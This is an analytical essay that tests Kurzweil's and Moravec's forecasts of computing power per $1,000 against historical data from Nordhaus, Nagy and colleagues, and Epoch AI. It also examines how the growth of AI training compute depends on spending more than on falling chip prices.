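W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Computing power, being proportional to W, also doubles at a fixed interval. To make the interval shrink, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that society spends on computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

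N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is resources times power per unit of cost:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Because of an algebraic slip, the 2001 essay's final formula, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), reduces to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. The appendix corrects the slip.

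In the corrected model, the growth rate of computing power is c₁c₂N, so it should rise as fast as spending. Kurzweil reports that the semiconductor industry's revenue grew 18% a year from 1958 to 2002, a total increase of about 1,450 times. If revenue is a fair proxy for N, the growth rate of computing power should have risen by the same factor. But in the formula he fitted to the historical data, it rises by a factor of only 1.7 over those years.

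The most likely explanation is diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more work as the easy ones run out. The model leaves this out, and even mild diminishing returns would remove its double exponential. If dW/dt is proportional to N × W^a, with a slightly below 1, then in the long run W grows as e^(c₄t/(1−a)), which is an ordinary exponential despite the growing resources. If a is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil considers that case and rejects it because matter and energy appear to be finite. He also gets a double exponential from a different equation, dW/dt = W + W ln W, in which the W ln W term represents the benefits of a growing network. The constants and the network effect are assumptions in both versions, so the equations show how acceleration could arise but are not evidence that it did.

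### The fitted formula

The projections come from a separate formula, which Kurzweil fitted to the data for twentieth-century machines:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the power of 3.4 is 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys 10⁻⁵ cps, or about one calculation a day. In 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4. The doubling times in the table follow from the slope of the curve at each date.

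| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 (2.5 billion) | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10^26.2 | 8 months |

The formula matches the long-run rise fairly well. Kurzweil compared an IBM mainframe he used as a student in 1967 with his $2,000 PC of 2004 and counted 24 doublings of MIPS per dollar in 37 years, while the formula gives 26.

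The curve fits the end of the century less well. All eleven machines in the 1999 table from 1979 onwards lie below it, the Pentium II by a factor of six. These machines matter most for a projection, and the curve starts the new century higher and steeper than their trend.

The unit also changes at that point. The 2001 essay states that data for 2000 and beyond "assume neural net connection calculations". These are the simple operations needed to imitate the connections between neurons, and Kurzweil estimates that they cost no more than a hundredth as much as conventional calculations. He switched to them because his brain estimate counts the same kind of operation, but the curve therefore joins additions on ordinary computers to cheaper operations on hardware that was not yet on sale. Kurzweil equates a factor of 100 with about six years, so without the switch his date of 2023 for a brain's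 worth of computing would become about 2029.

### The brain estimates and the dates

In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ cps for the brain. By 2005 he preferred estimates based on what parts of the brain accomplish. He took 10¹⁴ from Moravec's work on the retina and added two others:

- **Hearing:** Lloyd Watts, who built software models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain comes to about 10¹⁴.
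- **The cerebellum:** A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons needed 10⁸ cps, or 10,000 per neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that makes 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ cps to be conservative. In Moravec's units this is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure and the same as Sandberg's. Kurzweil thought that copying a particular person's mind might require simulating individual neurons in detail, at about 10¹⁹ cps.

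Kurzweil's fitted formula gives one human brain's computing power for $1,000 around 2023, whether the brain is estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The equivalent of 10 billion brains, his figure for the human race, costs $1,000 around 2049. The date for one brain doesn't depend on the double exponential, since plain annual doubling from 1 MIPS per $1,000 in 1990 also reaches 10 billion MIPS, the lower estimate, in 2023. The double exponential matters more for the later date, which annual doubling from 2023 would put at about 2056.

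Kurzweil gave several dates for when a $1,000 computer would match a human brain. His 1999 book gives 2019. *The Singularity Is Near* gives 2025 for general-purpose processors and 2023 in the appendix, but in the main text he settles on about 2020. He reached the 2020 date by assuming that specialised chips could deliver up to a thousand times as much computing per dollar, and that harnessing idle computers on the internet could add another factor of 100 or 1,000. In his 2008 Scientific American article, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, he gives 2055 as the date when $1,000 of computing would match the brains of the whole human race, and adds that he might be "off by a year or two".

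Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter, because an estimate a thousand times too low would delay his forecast by only about eight years. The delay would be that short only if the doubling time continued to shrink. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, which take 15 years at the 18-month pace that Moravec reported for the 1980s.

Kurzweil thought that intelligence would also require software, which he expected to take about a decade longer than the hardware, until the end of the 2020s, and to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. Moravec expected programmers to find what they needed once they had fast machines, whereas Kurzweil relied on other exponential trends, in the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the book's argument,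 points out that he never converts these trends into a date for finished software, so they don't show that it would be ready in time.

### A law of evolution and a Singularity

Moravec used the trend to predict when brain-equivalent hardware would become cheap. Kurzweil treats the same curve as one example of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to any evolutionary process, from the first cells to modern technology. Under this law, each stage produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage sooner. Success also attracts more resources, which speeds up growth further.

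The 1999 book derives this from a broader "Law of Time and Chaos", by which the time between important events grows longer as disorder increases and shorter as order increases. On this account, the young universe had little disorder and changed quickly, then slowed down as disorder grew, while evolution speeds up as it builds order. Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose, but he gives no unit for it that would apply to both a cell and a computer, and no rule for deciding which events count as important. The computing chart has a unit, but it covers only one technology over one century, so it can't show that biology follows the same law or that the law will keep computing on its curve.

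The law leads to the Singularity, Kurzweil's term for technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) gave the date as 2045, when newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing.

According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps) and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. That spending would add 10²⁶ cps a year, equal to the capacity of all living human brains. He judged this too small a change to count as the Singularity. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s, when the same spending would add 10³⁵ cps a year, a billion times the capacity of all living human brains.

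These steps don't match his formula. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps in about 13 years takes 30 doublings, or one every five months. The formula gives a doubling time of about nine months in 2040 and doesn't reach 10²⁶ cps until 2049.

The choice of a billion is a bigger problem than those few years. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil doesn't explain why adding the equivalent of all human brains every year would not transform society in the 2030s, while adding a billion times as much would in the 2040s. If the threshold were a thousand times the human total, his formula would put the Singularity in about 2034.

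## Whether the curve was accelerating and what happened to the forecasts

Kurzweil's later dates depend on a doubling time that keeps shrinking. If the doubling time fell sharply once, in the 1940s, and has fluctuated since, the chart would still bend upward but would give no reason to expect further acceleration.

### One break or a century of acceleration

In 2007, Nordhaus tested whether the curve was accelerating, using 253 devices that ranged from nineteenth-century calculators to the PCs of 2006. He estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell in each decade from 1945 and over the whole period before 1945. His rates are logarithmic, so a fall of 69% a year means that the cost halves each year.

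| Period | Annual fall in cost | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

The rate before 1945 is smaller than its margin of error, so it could be zero. The best-fitting date for the break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. After the break, the doubling time lengthened for three decades, dropped to 11 months, and then lengthened again, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil described it as shortening steadily. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

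Nordhaus also found much less progress before the war than Moravec did. Moravec estimated that machines were a thousand times faster than hand calculation by 1940, whereas Nordhaus puts the best pre-war machines at 10 to 100 times faster. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk worked six times as fast with an adding machine. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion won four out of five contests against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

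The pre-war evidence is limited, since Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940. His inclusion of operating costs also makes pre-war progress look slower, because a clerk still had to be paid to operate a better calculator. But computing speeds, which don't depend on wages, also rose slowly before the war.

Any curve this long has to join several measures of performance, and errors could build up at the joins. Nordhaus checked for this by having a 1.7 GHz Dell PC do simple additions and multiplications. Moravec's formula gave the PC a speed 470 billion times that of hand calculation, and the chain of benchmarks gave 410 billion. The joins therefore don't seem to have distorted the overall rise.

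Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, came closer to Kurzweil's view. They studied six series, covering data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each with and without cost. They kept only record-setting technologies, which avoids Hal's objection that poor performers had dropped off the chart. To each series they fitted the curve

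y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and the data determine α, β and λ. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year, and y becomes infinite at a finite date. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential.

They couldn't tell what should replace it, because the alternatives scored too closely. They compared this hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four.

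The three curves fit the past about equally well but "diverge wildly" when extended. To see why, suppose that all three double once a year in 2000:

- **Joined exponentials:** The doubling time stays at one year. Performance grows a billionfold by 2030.
- **Double exponential:** The doubling time shrinks by a fixed proportion, from four years in 1900 to one in 2000 and a quarter of a year in 2100. Performance grows about 160-billion-fold by 2030.
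- **Hyperbola:** The doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount, also from four years in 1900 to one in 2000, and reaches zero in 2033. Performance grows by a factor of about 10²³ by 2030.

Historical data determine the height of the curve quite well and its recent slope less well. A long extrapolation also depends on how the slope is changing, and scattered data barely constrain that.

Nordhaus's results and the Nagy tests are compatible. A line that is nearly flat until 1944 and steep afterwards is superexponential over the whole century, even if growth doesn't accelerate after 1944. Nagy and colleagues did not treat their breakpoints as technological revolutions, and they quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell almost any story by choosing the segments. But Nordhaus's break coincides with the arrival of electronic computers, which is a good reason to expect a change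 of pace at that point.

### Where the data came from

These studies are not fully independent, because they share data. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), much of Nordhaus's 2001 data came from Moravec, as did most of the data set that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Nagy and colleagues took their series from Koh and Magee. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) also took its series from Koh and Magee and extended the computing data to 2014.

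The main independent check is Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation. They used prices and speeds compiled by John McCallum, which don't appear to draw directly on Moravec's file. They found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, give or take about 0.3 years. The data derived from Moravec's show tenfold growth about every five years since the 1940s. Nordhaus also took many of the later machines in his 2007 study from McCallum's data.

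The post-war rise therefore doesn't depend on Moravec's file, but the pre-war part of the curve still largely does, and that part makes the curve look like a century of acceleration. AI Impacts suggested that someone check Moravec's data because so many people had reused it.

### Growth since 2000

Kurzweil's 2005 book included a projection of processor clock speeds up to 2016, based on an industry roadmap from 2002. The projection failed almost at once, because clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. Rieber and Muehlhauser found that computing per dollar was still growing exponentially in 2014, but that growth in memory had slowed. Memory chips had quadrupled in capacity every three years, but from 2006 to 2010 they only doubled.

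*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with standard benchmarks and chip prices, and found that progress in processors slowed after 2005 and again after 2015. Progress in graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI, slowed less. Epoch AI, a research group, has since measured the performance of the AI chips that companies bought, weighted by spending. The table converts the results to doubling times for computing per dollar.

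| Hardware | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2000–05 | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Processors | 2005–15 | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Processors | 2015–22 | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Graphics chips | 2006–15 | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Graphics chips | 2015–22 | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Cheapest hardware | about 2011–17 | 3 to 5 years | AI Impacts |
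| AI chips | 2023–25 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Kurzweil's formula | 2026 | 0.88 years | Kurzweil |

The 21-year figure is an average of four benchmarks, one of which became more expensive to run. On the two benchmarks that measure how many tasks a processor completes in a given time, computing per dollar doubled about every six or seven years.

The slowdown of the 2010s did not last, at least for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a range of 36% to 66%, which means doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years is a short period from which to infer a trend, especially when it includes such a jump, but even the top of Epoch AI's range is well below the 120% a year that Kurzweil's formula implies for 2026.

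### Scoring the dates

What $1,000 buys depends on which operations one counts.

**Processor instructions.** In Rieber and Muehlhauser's data, $1,000 bought about 630,000 MIPS in 2014. If processors have since improved at the rates Coyle and Hampton measured for 2015 to 2022, $1,000 buys between 1 million and 2.6 million MIPS in 2026.

AMD's Radeon RX 7600, a graphics card launched at $269 in 2023, can theoretically do about 22 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), or about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000.

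**8-bit operations.** Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* warns that its 32-bit figures may understate performance in AI, because AI programs often use less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation, and finds that a dollar bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second at the end of 2025. Multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by eight gives 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for $1,000.

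| Operation | Per second for $1,000 | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with the formula's 10¹⁷ for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor instruction, 2026 | 1–2.6 × 10¹² | 40 to 100 times too low | about 40,000 to 100,000 times too low |
| 32-bit, 2023 card | 8 × 10¹³ | slightly too low | about 1,200 times too low |
| 8-bit, AI chips of late 2025 | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | 1.75 times the target | about 570 times too low |

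The graphics card and AI chip figures leave out the price of the rest of the computer, which Moravec included. According to Nordhaus, a Pentium 4 cost $218 in late 2005 and the Dell PC around it cost $809, so including the whole computer could lower the figures by a factor of almost four. Adjusting for inflation would raise them, because American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998 and $1,000 then is worth about $2,000 now. Together, the two corrections would roughly halve the figures.

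Moravec's forecast of 100 million MIPS for $1,000 in the 2020s was therefore wrong when measured in MIPS, his own unit, but roughly right for graphics and AI chips. The 32-bit comparison is probably the fairest, because his target came from programs that detect edges and motion in images, which is repetitive arithmetic that graphics chips do well. Grace (2015) also used a conversion by Sandberg and Bostrom that makes 100 million MIPS equal to only 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than half of what $1,000 buys at the 2023 card's price. But that conversion is based on benchmark results from older computers, while the card's figure is a theoretical peak.

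By 2009 Moravec had become less optimistic. He thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990, and he expected home computers to need another 20 or 30 years to reach his target, which put the date between 2029 and 2039. He would have had less reason to push the date back if he had counted graphics chips.

Kurzweil's forecast was wrong in every unit. The 8-bit comparison is the most generous to him and also the closest match to his forecast, because he had switched to simple neural-network calculations for the years after 2000. Even in that comparison, his formula put the level reached at the end of 2025 in 2017. If computing power per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second, his estimate for one brain, in about 2035. His dates for this ranged from 2019 to 2025.

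The text of Kurzweil's 2005 book expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, later than the formula does. Reaching that level by 2032 would still require computing power per dollar to double every eight months. According to a timeline in the German computer magazine Computerwoche, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a thousand human brains by 2030, which would require even faster growth.

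#### Kurzweil's revised figures

Kurzweil updated the chart in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Honigmann, who reviewed the book for the Spectator, reports that a dollar bought 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion when the book came out. Kurzweil gave 135 billion in an interview with the radio programme Science Friday and 500 billion in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. For $1,000, the last three figures come to between 4.8 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁴ computations per second, roughly 1/200 to 1/20 of what he had predicted for 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay that uses the data in the book's appendix, puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude.

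The two newest points are also uncertain. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of the book, notes that they are Google AI chips, which customers could rent but not buy, so Kurzweil had to estimate a price. The reviewer drew a line through the chart and got a doubling every 18.4 months over 80 years. Kurzweil now describes the trend as "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", much as he did in 1999, before he adopted the double exponential.

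He also lowered his estimate of the brain from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second. By that estimate, 135 billion calculations per second per dollar is enough for $1,000 to match a brain. The new estimate has some basis, because two of the three brain estimates he discussed in 2005 were already 10¹⁴. But it lowered the target a hundredfold, about as much as the hardware had fallen short. Moravec's date had similarly held through the 1990s because a harder target and faster growth cancelled out.

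### Spending and price in the growth of AI

Moravec expected AI to improve as the computers that researchers could afford got faster, and he thought human-like machines would make economic sense at about $1,000. Instead, companies began to spend enormous sums. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, close to the total, and on a logarithmic scale spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. Over six years, fivefold annual growth multiplies computing by about 16,000, whereas growth in performance per dollar alone would have multiplied it by 11.

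These rates cover different periods, but Epoch AI's data on chip sales show the same split within a single period. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold.

The $1,000 threshold has therefore been a poor guide to when anyone would build large machines for AI. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the data centre can do about 3 × 10²¹, which is 30 million times Moravec's estimate for a human brain. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, that many H100s would cost $39 billion. Companies can spread that cost over many customers by copying the trained model, much as Moravec expected robot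 makers to do.

Defenders of the chart can reply that cheap hardware made the spending possible. The Cato Institute's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book credits affordable computing power and training data with the success of neural networks. The long-run price figures strongly support the defenders' reply. At the 1996 Pentium PC's price per unit of computing power, and counting an 8-bit operation as one instruction, the capacity of Colossus 2 would cost about $35 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. Decades of falling prices brought such a machine within reach of a large company. Since 2020, the growth rate of AI systems has depended mainly on how much companies were willing to pay.

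In Kurzweil's feedback model, a 16-fold rise in spending should have shortened the doubling time sharply. But engineers need years to turn money into better chips, so three years is too short for a decisive test. Heavy demand can also keep prices up. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns relatively high margins, and that Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip, partly because Google pays only the cost of procuring the chip.

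The hardware also became affordable before machines reached human-level intelligence. In 2015, Grace calculated that computing equal to Moravec's estimate of the brain cost about $3 an hour, far less than most skilled workers, and remarked that if hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. This is evidence against a simple version of Moravec's premise, that programs quickly follow the hardware. It is weaker evidence against a version that allows for training, which takes far more computing than running the finished program.

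More recent progress doesn't follow chip prices closely either. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which depends on both new training methods and more computing per answer. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) looked at a longer period and found that many measures of AI progress had grown exponentially at roughly constant rates. AI patents and publications lagged behind the hardware, doubling only every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. However, these counts are a crude measure of what machines can do.
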